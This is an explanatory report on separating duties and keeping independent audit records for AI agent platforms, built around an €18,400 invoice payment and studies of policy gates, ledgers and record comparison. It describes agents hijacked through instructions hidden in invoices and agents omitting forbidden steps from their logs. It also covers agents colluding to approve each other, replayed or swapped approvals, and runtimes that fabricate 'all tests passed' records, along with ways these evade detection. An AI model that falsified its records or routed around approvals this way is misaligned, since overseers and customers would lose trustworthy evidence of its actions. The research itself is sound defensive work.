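# Separation of duties and independent audit infrastructure for AI agent platforms

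## What an agent platform and its audit store are

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model produces text and also calls other programs to take actions such as sending email, editing records and issuing payments. Agents run on platforms, and the company that runs the platform often keeps the only detailed record of what the agents did. If a payment goes wrong, the customer or a regulator has to rely on that record, even though the company that wrote it may be at fault. Accountants dealt with the same problem long before computers through separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can both carry it out and approve or conceal it. Independent audit infrastructure applies this idea to the records, so that people outside the platform company's control can keep or check them.

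For the thing that acts there is an official definition. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute and two security agencies, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools. ("Super intelligence" is now simply the federal term for AI; NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page, traces the change to an executive order of 29 September 2026.)

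An agent platform is the software and services that run AI agents. It includes the runtime, which feeds the model its instructions and carries out its requests, along with the connections to outside tools, the credentials the agent uses to log in to other systems, and usually the logs. The platform operator is the company that runs the platform. The customer, or deployer in the EU AI Act's terms, is the organisation that uses the platform to run agents for its own purposes.

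### One invoice, from instruction to audit

Suppose a furniture maker owes a supplier €18,400 for timber. A clerk in accounts payable tells an agent to pay the invoices that fall due this week. The furniture maker is the customer, and its clerk is in charge at this step.

The agent reads the invoice, compares it with the purchase order and proposes a payment. The platform operator controls the software at this stage, even if another company supplies the model. The operator's runtime sends the text to the model and turns the reply into a request.

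The sum exceeds the clerk's limit, so the runtime pauses until a finance manager approves the payment. The manager makes this decision on the customer's behalf. But the operator usually owns both the screen that displays the payee and amount and the software that sends the manager's decision back to the agent, so the manager relies on the operator to display the payment correctly.

The next step is the tool call, a structured request to another program. In this case, the request goes to the bank's payment interface with a credential that proves the customer has given access. The operator is responsible for sending it. It may go through a gateway, a component that an agent's requests must pass through and that can record or block them. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend routing any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway. The bank then moves the money and records the payment in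 its own books.

The recorder is the component that writes down what the agent did. It may be the agent itself, the runtime, the gateway or the service the agent calls. It writes audit records, which are entries showing what an agent did, when, and under whose authority, kept so that others can check them. The audit store holds these records. In the simplest arrangement, the operator runs both the recorder and the store on machines rented from a hosting provider. Some designs add a witness, an outside party that verifies that entries have only been added to the log, then signs short digests of it.

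In the last step, months later, an auditor selects the €18,400 payment from a bank statement, looks for the matching audit record and tries to establish who approved the payment. The auditor may work for the customer, the operator or an outside firm.

The customer gave the order and the approval, but almost everything the auditor will look at has passed through the operator's hands. The exception is the bank's entry, which is valuable for that reason. However, it confirms only that money went to a certain account on a certain day, not which manager agreed to the payment or what the agent had read beforehand. Even a routine invoice thus involves several parties. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who list auditability among ten principles for managing agents in an international report on AI safety, find that responsibility for managing agents is spread across developers, deployers,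 cloud providers and open-source projects.

### Debugging logs and audit records

Nearly all software keeps logs, but those logs may not help an auditor. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) distinguishes debugging logs from audit records, which production systems tend to conflate. A debugging log helps a developer during an incident. It is loosely structured, contains only what the code's author chose to emit, and isn't guaranteed to be complete or unaltered. An audit record is for an auditor or investigator who arrives long afterwards, perhaps with access to only part of the system. Tallam therefore wants every decision to produce a record, every record to follow one schema, any later alteration to be detectable, and the records to remain interpretable when some are missing.

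For the timber payment, a debugging log might record that the bank's interface timed out once and accepted the second attempt. That is useful to an engineer, but the auditor needs other information. Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US standards institute NIST, sets the minimum: the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of anyone or anything associated with it.

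Agents complicate the last item. The clerk instructed an agent, which may have passed the job to a second agent that called a payment tool. If the record names only the final caller, the auditor cannot tell who authorized the payment. Tallam would therefore store the whole delegation chain in each record, along with the decision, the policy clauses behind it, whether each enforcement point carried it out, and identifiers that link to related records.

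Many deployments fall well short of this because the agent logs in as the clerk. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, compares the practice to giving another person your password. The logs then attribute every action to the clerk, so an investigator cannot tell whether the human or the agent was responsible. NIST says shared credentials are especially harmful in financial transactions, and that agents need their own identifiers, bound to the identity of their operator. In its 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST was still asking the public how an enterprise might identify its agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the planned project would examine ways to trace each action to the agent's identity, and from there to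 the human who delegated the permission.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior user approval", and allows three results: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record is not enough to decide. The paper proves that if a field the rule depends on is missing from all the relevant entries, the record is not enough to decide, however many events the system logged. If the schema on the furniture maker's platform has no field for the approver's identity, no amount of logging will show that a manager approved the payment.

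Records can also lack context, even when they include every action. In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, an agent tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, changes the text and gets human approval on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the sent email cannot tell whether the agent passed the check the first time or worked around it. The paper therefore distinguishes between auditing, auditability and accountability. Auditing is reconstructing what happened, and auditability is the system property that makes this possible. Accountability, the goal, is being able to determine compliance and assign responsibility.

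The records need both integrity and completeness. Integrity means that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the stored records, so an administrator who deletes the entry for the timber payment violates it. Completeness means that every relevant action has a record. If the recorder misses a payment, the log is incomplete even if its stored records are intact.

### Separation of duties, from the ledger to the computer

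Bookkeepers split a payment into separate jobs for different people: authorising it, handling the money, entering it in the ledger, and reconciling the ledger with the bank statement. A clerk who can both add suppliers and release payments can invent a supplier and collect the money. If the same clerk also keeps the ledger, the theft may go unnoticed. Separating the jobs prevents this easiest kind of theft because the clerk would need an accomplice, but it does not stop two people who agree to steal together.

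NIST applies this to computing through two controls. One of them, AC-5 (separation of duties), requires an organisation to identify and document which duties of individuals need separating, and then define access rights that support the division. Its stated aim is the same as in bookkeeping, to reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". One example in the text, which applies directly to agent platforms, is that the staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions.

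AU-9, protection of audit information, requires an organisation to protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert designated people when it detects any of these. "Audit information" includes the log settings, because switching off an event type can hide activity as effectively as deleting the entries, and it leaves less evidence.

Two of NIST's optional enhancements to AU-9 matter most here. AU-9(2) has the organisation store audit records on a physically different system or component from the one being audited, so that an intruder who takes over the audited system does not also get the records. AU-9(4) lets only a subset of privileged users manage logging because, NIST reasons, privileged users who are themselves audited may inhibit audit activities or modify the records. In the invoice example, AU-9(2) moves the payment record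 off the machine that runs the agent, and AU-9(4) stops the engineer who maintains the agent from managing its log. Other enhancements require two people to approve a deletion or give some administrators read-only access.

These are good controls, but an organisation can satisfy all of them without involving anyone outside it. The organisation itself decides which duties to separate, which administrators to trust, and which deletions need a second signature. AU-9 forbids *unauthorised* modification, and the organisation's management decides what counts as authorised. The controls protect a company against intruders and its own staff, but they are much less useful to a customer who doubts the company.

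AC-5 refers to the duties of "individuals", whereas neighbouring controls on access and on proof of authorship explicitly cover processes acting on a person's behalf. It is therefore unclear how far AC-5 applies to the duties of a software agent. NIST plans versions of the catalogue for single-agent and multi-agent systems, but in October 2026 its project page still listed both as proposed use cases.

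### Who might alter or omit a record

Four parties stand close enough to the record of the timber payment to falsify it or keep it from existing.

The agent itself could tamper with the log if it writes its own entries or holds credentials that reach the store. A model that training has pushed towards finishing tasks may get further by leaving out a failed or forbidden step that would have led someone to stop it. An attacker who has hijacked the agent through instructions hidden in the invoice gains time if the log omits what the agent did. NIST, NSA and CISA advise designing controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, and a log that the agent can edit is a misconfiguration. The same guidance gives unauthorised financial transactions as an example of what an agent might do without being instructed to.

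The customer's staff may have reasons to alter audit records that existed long before agents. A clerk who has paid a sham supplier wants the entry deleted, and a manager who approved it without reading may want it to show a careful review. A clerk whose agent logs in under the clerk's name can now also blame the software. The customer company may also benefit from altering records, for instance by removing evidence of its own careless instructions before it claims damages from the operator.

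The platform operator can gain from a false or incomplete record when the platform is at fault, for example if a bug paid the invoice twice or the payment went through even though the approval step failed. The record is then the customer's evidence in a claim against the company that stores it. Even when the company would rather be honest, an individual engineer may have a mistake to hide. The operator also has the most control of the four, since it typically runs the recorder, the settings and the store. It seldom needs to alter anything, because it can choose not to log a type of event, or to keep entries for only thirty days when disputes take a year. Even careful designs tend to assume that the operator is honest. Tallam counts insiders who misuse elevated authority as adversaries, yet places the component that makes the decisions and signs the records inside the trust boundary, and doesn't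 list its compromise among the threats the architecture addresses.

The hosting provider owns the underlying machines. It can delete a disk or restore an old copy, which would replace the log with an older, shorter version. It has little reason to care about a timber invoice, but it might want to hide its own failures, such as lost data or a break-in. If it also runs the agent platform, it has all of the operator's reasons for hiding things as well.

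### Four kinds of separation

People who call an audit store "separate" can mean quite different things by it.

| What is separate | In the invoice case | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights | The engineer who maintains the payment agent cannot delete its records | An administrator who can change the rights |
| Systems | The records sit on another machine, with its own logins | A person or team that controls both machines |
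| Organisations | A body with its own management, which the operator cannot instruct, keeps the records | Collusion, or dependence on the operator's fees |
| Legal entities | A separately incorporated company keeps the records | A parent company that owns both |

AU-9(4) separates access rights, and AU-9(2) separates systems. Both controls can restrain an agent, a dishonest engineer or an outside intruder, but not the operator's management, which can order staff to change the access rights or wipe both machines.

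People most often confuse the last two rows. A subsidiary that stores the audit records is a separate legal entity named on the contract, but its parent can still appoint its directors and set its budget. An internal audit department that reports to the board has some organisational distance from the engineers it examines but no legal separation from them. Incorporation gives the customer a second company that can owe it contractual duties and that it can sue. Whether that company would refuse an instruction from the platform operator depends on who controls it.

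## Dividing duties inside an agent platform

An operator can separate access rights and systems on its own platform without anyone else's help. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built a small system of this kind for agents that run commands and change files, then attacked it to test how much the separation achieved. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher and covers one implementation on one Windows machine, so the figures may not carry over to a commercial platform. They are still worth examining because Jing isolated the effect of some of the layers and reported what failed.

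### What each role receives and passes on

Jing assumes that the agent is working against its user, or that an attacker has hijacked it through text it has read. Such an agent can send any command, change a file after approval, and try to forge or reuse an approval. It cannot write to the rules, the log or the program that applies the rules, because they are outside the part of the disk open to it.

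A planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor separate the agent from the operating system. Jing compares the arrangement to the Three Departments of imperial China, where one office drafted orders, another reviewed them and a third carried them out. Under NIST's AC-5 control, organizations divide duties among staff in a similar way.

The planner receives the task and drafts an action but cannot run it. It can submit the draft as a line of command text or as a structured intent, which is a form containing full file paths, typed arguments and an operation chosen from a fixed list. The structured intent is easier to judge because the gate doesn't have to predict what command text will do. For the timber payment, the form might have separate fields for the payee's account, the amount and the invoice number.

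The policy gate compares the draft with a file of 17 rules and returns one of three verdicts. ALLOW lets the action proceed automatically. ASK refers it to a person, and the gate refuses the action if nobody answers within a fixed time. DENY stops the action unless someone explicitly overrides it. The gate is ordinary code with no language model, so the same action under the same policy gets the same verdict, whichever model proposed it.

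If the action may go ahead, the executor receives a single-use approval. The executor checks the approval again, runs the action and records the approval as used. Each stage also adds a line to the log, which Jing calls a ledger. A complete entry contains the gate's decision, the execution, a receipt and a closing line.

The auditor reads the ledger on a schedule and reports anything unresolved. It does not control whether an action runs, so it can find a bad payment but not prevent one.

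*Proof of Execution* (2026), a related design, also separates planning, authorising, changing and recording. It argues that without this separation, the planner ends up executing its own plans unnoticed, and the trace is the only evidence of its own accuracy. An auditor who reads such a trace learns only what the agent reported about its own conduct.

### Why an approval covers exact bytes and works once

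Suppose the gate approves a script that pays the timber supplier €18,400. A hijacked agent could change the account number while the script is on disk waiting to run. If the approval refers only to a description of the payment, it will still be valid, and the executor will run the altered script.

Jing's first version had this flaw. It checked a digest (a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the original changes) of the stated intent, but not of the file that would run. Jing exposed a decoy file to seven variants of the swap, and two deleted it. In the corrected version, the gate computes a digest of the waiting file when it makes its decision, and both the gate and the executor recompute it before the file runs. None of the seven variants ran after this change. Across the 31 benchmark cases involving altered actions or misused approvals, the executor's extra check raised the share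 blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

An unaltered payment can still do damage if it goes out twice. With a reusable approval, the agent could pay the supplier again next week, and the audit record would show a genuine approval both times. One of Jing's versions allowed this reuse and blocked only 77.8% of replay attempts. Making each approval single-use raised the figure to 100%. Jing has the executor itself record each approval as used, because a separate step could fail without an error message and leave the approval valid.

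Several other designs use the same two rules. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) covers payments that an agent makes in a web browser. It stores the recipient and the amount when the person approves, compares them with the request as it leaves the browser, and cancels the payment if they differ. In *ZeroGate* (2026), before the action goes out, the gate verifies a signed pass and records in a database that the pass has been used. *L3M* (2026) also prohibits any party from running a program it wrote, and the approval specifies the program's exact bytes.

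OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security checklists, now has one for AI systems. A pre-release text of its chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, calls for approvals that are cryptographically tied to the action's exact parameters, expire after a set time and work only once. It also requires the approval screen to show the action in full, including the recipient and the amount. The cryptographic tie protects the approver if someone changes the details later, but not if the screen showed the wrong payee to begin with.

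Programmers already work under a version of the rule. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the code-hosting site cancels an approval by Copilot, its AI assistant, when anyone changes the code under review, as it does with a human reviewer's approval.

### How many attacks got through

Jing's benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get round the rules, 31 attacks on the approval process, and 32 deliberate faults such as a missing policy file. Jing finalized the cases before testing, then ran them against eight variants of the system, from an agent with no controls to the full deployed system. The attack rates below cover the 117 attempts to get round the rules that could have run on the machine.

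| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, no controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate that checks command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| The full set of roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| The full set of roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox in the last row is an operating-system restriction on where a program may write. It accounts for the fall from 30.8% to 7.7%, since nothing else changed in that comparison, as Jing acknowledges. With the roles alone, almost a third of the attacks still succeeded. The sandbox is a useful precaution, but it doesn't divide a task between parties, so the headline result can't be credited entirely to separation of duties.

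The 7.7% is also less reliable than it looks, because Jing used a software model to predict what the sandbox would do instead of running every case in the deployed system. When Jing ran 94 of the attack commands against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable test and five of those had an effect, or 7.6%. The two rates are nearly identical, but the model had predicted five successes among the commands, and none of them was among the five that occurred. A more convincing test compared the same commands with the sandbox on and off. In 45 of 88 usable pairs, the command was refused with the sandbox on and executed with it off, and the reverse never happened.

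The sandbox also caused all the wrongful denials. It blocked 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, although the gate had refused none of them. With only 54 tasks, Jing's confidence interval for the denial rate runs from about 5% to 22%. The gate's rules permitted work in the computer's temporary folder as well as the workspace, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's own directory, so the gate could approve a task that the sandbox then blocked. Aligning the two boundaries should prevent many of these denials, though somebody has to keep them aligned. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

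A much simpler alternative would be to tell the model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing tested this with three hosted models, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Each received the same instruction and judged 150 of the benchmark's cases five times. Together, they permitted the dangerous operation in 349 of 447 usable answers (78.1%).

Jing counts a model's request for approval as permission, reasoning that an agent running alone, or under an attacker's control, would grant its own request. A model that followed the instruction and stopped to ask therefore still adds to the 78.1%, so the figure doesn't measure how often models ignored the instruction. GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in about a third of all its calls and never refused, so it scored 100% on the dangerous operations. Jing applies the same rule to the gate's ASK verdicts, so the method doesn't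 favour the gate, but the models saw a smaller sample of cases, which makes the comparison rough.

Jing ran the models at their least random setting, but their five answers to the same case still agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. An operator who relies on the prompt therefore can't predict whether a particular payment will stop for approval, and an auditor who repeats the request later may get a different answer.

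### Records that vanish under load

When Jing ran the benchmark one action at a time, the ledger held a decision, execution, receipt and closing line for every action. Real platforms run many agents at once, so Jing also had several processes write to the ledger together. The ledger lost 9.66% of the records with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Twelve lines were also torn, with only part of each entry surviving.

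Nobody had attacked the ledger, and no error message reported the loss. An auditor looking for the manager's approval of the timber payment would not find it and could not tell whether the manager had never given it or the file had lost it. A gap can also do direct harm in Jing's system, because the software checks the ledger to see whether an approval has already been used. A missing line could make a used approval look unused.

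Jing's fairly simple repair made each process lock the file, write its entry in one go and wait until the operating system had saved it to disk. Losses then fell to zero in all five repetitions with one, two, four and eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. An operator with a busy platform therefore has a commercial reason to leave the safer setting off. Damaged lines remained a separate problem, because the program that reads the ledger skips them silently unless a health check counts them.

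Lookups also slowed as the ledger grew. With 50,000 lines, finding a newly issued approval took about 164 milliseconds because the software read the whole file. Jing estimates that a deployment making a few hundred decisions a day would reach that size in a month or two. Reading backwards from the end of the file cut the time to under a millisecond, although finding the oldest records still took 228 milliseconds.

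Other systems also lose records, sometimes by design. According to *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), Open Policy Agent, a program that makes the same kind of decisions as Jing's gate, holds its decision logs in memory and discards the oldest when the space fills up. The same paper cites a language model gateway whose first audit queue lost data in production without alerting anyone. Even systems built to reveal tampering often drop large volumes of logs under high load, according to *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025).

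Tests, rather than design review, revealed all four serious defects Jing reports, including the lost records. One made the system look safer because a programming mistake caused two kinds of structured request to fail every time, and the software reported each failure as a denial. Anyone who looked only at the overall figures would have thought the gate was strict, when part of it didn't work.

### When agents approve one another

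Jing's experiment has one agent and leaves collusion between agents out of scope. That is a serious omission because many platforms now use several agents, and their operators may be tempted to make one of them the approver. Kovrr's *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI governance software, argues that separation of duties works because people cannot approve their own requests, whereas agents can, "by routing through each other". Suppose one agent may draft a payment instruction, another may check its format, and a third may submit any instruction that has passed the check. Each permission looks modest in a review, but together they let the agents pay anyone, which nobody meant to allow.

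Dividing duties between agents can fail even when the agents don't share an owner's instructions or an explicit plan. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studied pairs of agents that judge each other's work and can talk beforehand, so they can promise to accept each other's work. It reports that collusion persists even after the experimenters remove the incentive and replace the partner. Two agents built on the same model may also share its blind spots, so the second can approve the first one's mistake without any agreement between them.

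Kovrr's remedy is to put proposing and approving identities in separate tiers and forbid any chain of delegation between them. *L3M* similarly lets an agent grant permissions to agents it creates, but never to itself. These rules block the obvious routes to self-approval, but they don't ensure that the approving agent judges well. There is therefore a strong case for giving the decision to deterministic code or to a person with separate authority, rather than to any agent.

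Nobody can persuade code to change a decision. OWASP's agent chapter requires a policy engine or ordinary application logic, never the model, to make access decisions. Code is also cheap. Jing's gate has no model-call costs, whereas the prompted models cost an average of $0.22 per decision.

But code can check only what its rules cover, and its verdicts depend on the facts it receives. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) points out that if an agent falsifies the context, the gate returns a verdict that is deterministic but false. If the gate permits payments that match a purchase order, and the agent supplies the purchase order, the agent has in effect approved its own payment. The gate itself has to fetch the order from the furniture maker's records, or get it from a component the agent does not control.

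A person can catch what the rules missed, provided that person did not make the request. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes one such arrangement. When Copilot writes a change and asks a developer to review it, that developer's approval does not count towards the number the project requires, so another reviewer must approve the change. In September 2026, GitHub loosened the requirement for human approval by letting administrators count Copilot's own approvals towards the required number, although the setting is off by default. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's full reviews to changes written by Copilot's coding agent. Neither announcement settles whether Copilot may approve a change that it wrote, which is the most important case for separation of duties.

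People are also less vigilant than the argument requires. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment, the company inserted one clearly dangerous command into the prompts shown to 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. A separate AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss, and it counts against the view that a model should never decide which actions to allow.

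The classifier's result does not justify relying on fellow agents for approval, because even this purpose-built check on another agent's actions let through about one dangerous command in nine. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. In the same data, users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that human review is more useful when people are shown a plan. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises pausing only for high-risk actions, because people who are sent everything end up approving it without proper review. For the furniture maker, that would mean letting code handle routine invoices and having the finance manager carefully review the few large ones.

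### One operator still holds every role

The auditor that Jing calls independent is independent of the agent but not of the operator. The agent cannot reach the gate, the rules, the ledger or the auditor, so a hijacked agent cannot alter the record afterwards. The operator has access to all four, so an engineer with the right permissions could temporarily loosen one of the 17 rules or delete a line from the ledger. Jing stores digests of the gate and the rules so that later changes can be detected, but if the operator holds the digests, detection depends on the operator.

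The division can be even weaker in practice. *ZeroGate* assigns approval and execution to different components, but describes them as logical responsibilities, not separately secured services. Someone who breaks into such a system may gain several roles at once.

So the arrangement restrains the agent but, like NIST's controls, does little to protect the customer from the operator. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) identifies the same weakness, noting that auditors and regulators have to trust logs "produced by the party whose conduct is under examination".

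The later version of that text, *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), proposes moving one duty, approval, out of the platform. The approver holds a private key and uses it to sign one exact action before it runs. An outsider can later check the signature, and a record that the approval was used, without contacting the operator. The scheme is a company's proposal to the internet's standards body, not an adopted standard. If the finance manager held such a key, the operator could not invent the manager's approval afterwards. The operator could still send a payment that nobody had signed, and the customer would then need a record of that payment from a source other than the operator's ledger.

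## Who should write the record of an agent's actions

The best outside recorder for an unsigned payment depends on what the record has to prove. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026), a book chapter that extends the work of Nian and colleagues, describes what records can and cannot prove about an agent.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Companies make claims such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues argue that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The parties must fix these terms before anyone reaches a verdict. The idea comes from accounting, where a practitioner taking on an assurance job first asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable.

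An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action complied with a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action broke the policy. It is supported if the records show that they captured every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record. Some violations are omissions, such as acting without a required approval. An auditor can establish one only if the record that should hold the approval is complete, because otherwise the approval may have been given and its record lost.

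Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. A single unapproved payment contradicts the claim that a manager approves every payment, even if records of other payments are missing. Supporting the claim takes evidence about every payment, including any that the log omits. The operator's own log may therefore be enough to show that a payment took place, but not that no others did.

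### Same records, different histories

Zhao and colleagues prove this last point under an explicit model. The audited party, which is the agent together with the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that did not happen. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge those records. The model also assumes that when the independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.

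A rule that reaches verdicts from the records alone is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. The same-records lemma states that a sound rule must return "undecidable" for two possible histories of the same month if they leave identical records but the claim is true in one and false in the other.

The rule uses only the records, so it gives H₁ and H₂ the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for H₂, and "contradicted" would be wrong for H₁, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

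Suppose the operator's log lists 40 payments for the furniture maker, all with approvals. Those may have been the only payments, or the agent may have made a forty-first that nobody approved and that the log omits. An auditor who has only the log cannot tell which happened. More generally, if a violating action could always have happened without changing the independent records, no sound rule can support the claim that no violation occurred.

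Signatures and hash chains do not change this result. In a hash chain, each entry includes a digest of the one before it, so later edits show up. But the 40 entries are the same in both histories, as are their signatures, their digests and any checkpoint of them that an outsider holds, so the log passes verification in either case. These methods protect the integrity of what the audited party wrote but not its completeness, so they cannot reveal the missing payment.

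A similar argument applies to approvals. If only the operator's software recorded the manager's click, the same records could exist even if the manager never clicked. If an independent system recorded the approval but not the payee or the amount, the manager could have approved a different payment. This is the formal argument for Schrock's proposal that approvers sign exact actions with their own keys.

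These proofs depend heavily on their assumptions. One is that an agent never invents an entry, which is generous because an agent might log a check it skipped. The lemma holds without this assumption, since dropping it only adds more possible histories, but it weakens the contradictions that rely on the agent's own entry to show that an action took place. The results also give conditions that are necessary but not sufficient. A gateway's log can support a claim only if no relevant action can bypass the gateway.

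### Three emails in the log, four at the gateway

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the verdicts with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them to outsiders. They wrote the records for teaching and ran no agent. The checkable version of the firm's claim is that the agent followed a particular policy whenever it emailed an attachment to an outsider in March. The policy requires a grant, which is a permission that names the recipient and the exact attachment and that a signed-in person approved before the email went out. The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server records the grants, and a mail gateway records every delivery.

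For one email, the records from the agent, the server and the gateway match on the recipient and the attachment, so it met the policy. Another email has no grant, only a confirmation from the agent's chat window, which shows just that the agent's interface logged a click under someone's account. Because the server's log is complete for the period, this one email is enough to contradict the claim for the whole of March. A third email was sent during an hour for which a storage migration destroyed the server's log, so nobody can determine whether it had a grant.

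In the last example, the agent's log has valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

It is undecidable whether the fourth email violated the policy. The authorization server has no grant for it, but the policy covers only emails that the agent sent, and the gateway cannot identify who was using the account. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gateway should also record which program sent each message.

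In this case, the outside records come from other teams in the same firm. The IT department exports the gateway log, and the identity team exports the grants. These records can reveal carelessness or dishonesty in the team that runs the agent, but they offer much less to a client who doubts the firm as a whole, because all of these teams answer to the same management.

### Making an agent's software write false records

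Zhao and colleagues did not test their method, but they cite an experiment on coding agents in *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), where the runtime both calls the tools and writes the record. Dai and colleagues first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the runtime. Thirteen frameworks had nothing of the kind, and the other three had only an append-only log that the runtime itself writes. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company also found no such record.

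The researchers tested whether a hash chain would help by adding one to the record kept by aider, an open-source coding agent, and then making aider falsify the record as it worked. In 14 runs, aider omitted the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph that the model had never produced, reporting that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, so it detected none of the falsifications. A log kept outside the runtime exposed all 28.

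This outside log, which the paper calls a ledger, covers two things a runtime cannot avoid: calling the model and acting on its surroundings. It stores every request to the model and every reply, along with the programs that start and the files that change. A script then compares the ledger with the runtime's record, treating text found only in the ledger as an omission from the record and text found only in the record as a fabrication or an alteration. The script found no discrepancies in 28 honest runs of aider.

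The hash chain was bound to fail, because it covers only what the runtime wrote. The harder tests are more informative, because it was less obvious that an outside ledger could catch falsehoods without constant false alarms. In the best of them, Dai and colleagues fixed their comparison rules before collecting 84 new runs, then altered copies of 66 of the records. The comparison found 64 of the 66 alterations and reported no fabrications or alterations in the 84 originals.

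An earlier test produced many more false alarms. With only the exceptions named in advance, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model and so never reaches the ledger. Adding more exceptions cut the number to one, but the researchers added them after seeing the records.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second log. One language model flagged only 49% of altered records, though it wrongly flagged only 5% of unaltered ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, did worse, flagging 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones.

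The ledger also revealed unplanned omissions. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records. Most were calls that SWE-agent had refused to run, so they probably did no harm. Still, an auditor who wanted to know what the model had attempted would see no sign that calls were missing.

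Someone who knows the comparison rules can exploit them. Dai and colleagues gave a language model the rules and the ledger, and asked it to add one falsehood to each of 100 records without being detected. The rules caught all 65 falsehoods that used newly written text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record, because they checked only whether the model had ever produced that sentence. A small fix then caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one agent.

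A runtime can also falsify part of the ledger by giving the model the same false information that it writes in the record. The researchers tested this by changing failed test results to passes before they reached the model, so the log of model traffic also contained the false results. The log of programs still held the test's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed. An exit code reveals little else, however, and would not show that the runtime had changed a figure in a report.

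Someone with full control of the ledger's database could rewrite it, so the ledger is only as trustworthy as the party that runs it. Dai and colleagues therefore obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and the copies matched the ledger byte for byte. These copies are valuable outside evidence, but they cover what passed between the runtime and the model, not what the agent's programs did. They may also be incomplete, since the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls for two other agents. The tests involved five coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes, so they don't show how well the comparison would work for payments or email.

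### What each recorder can and cannot see

The choice of recorder affects both who can falsify the record and which actions it can cover.

| Recorder | Who usually controls it | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The platform operator, or an attacker who has hijacked the agent | What the runtime or a tool does without reporting back |
| The runtime | The platform operator | What a program does after the runtime starts it, and other uses of the same account |
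| A sidecar, a separate program beside the agent | Whoever runs the machine, usually the operator | Events on other machines, and often who approved an action |
| A gateway | The operator, the customer or an outside firm | Requests that take another route, and work inside the platform |
| The called service | The service's owner | Calls to other services, and the instructions behind a call |

An agent's own log is easy to produce and can include its stated reasons for an action, which few other recorders could capture. But it is also the record that a hijacked agent can most easily falsify. Having the runtime write the record instead removes that weakness. In the design from *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the runtime carries out each tool call and signs a receipt with a key that the model cannot access. If the model reports a payment that never happened, no receipt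 will match it.

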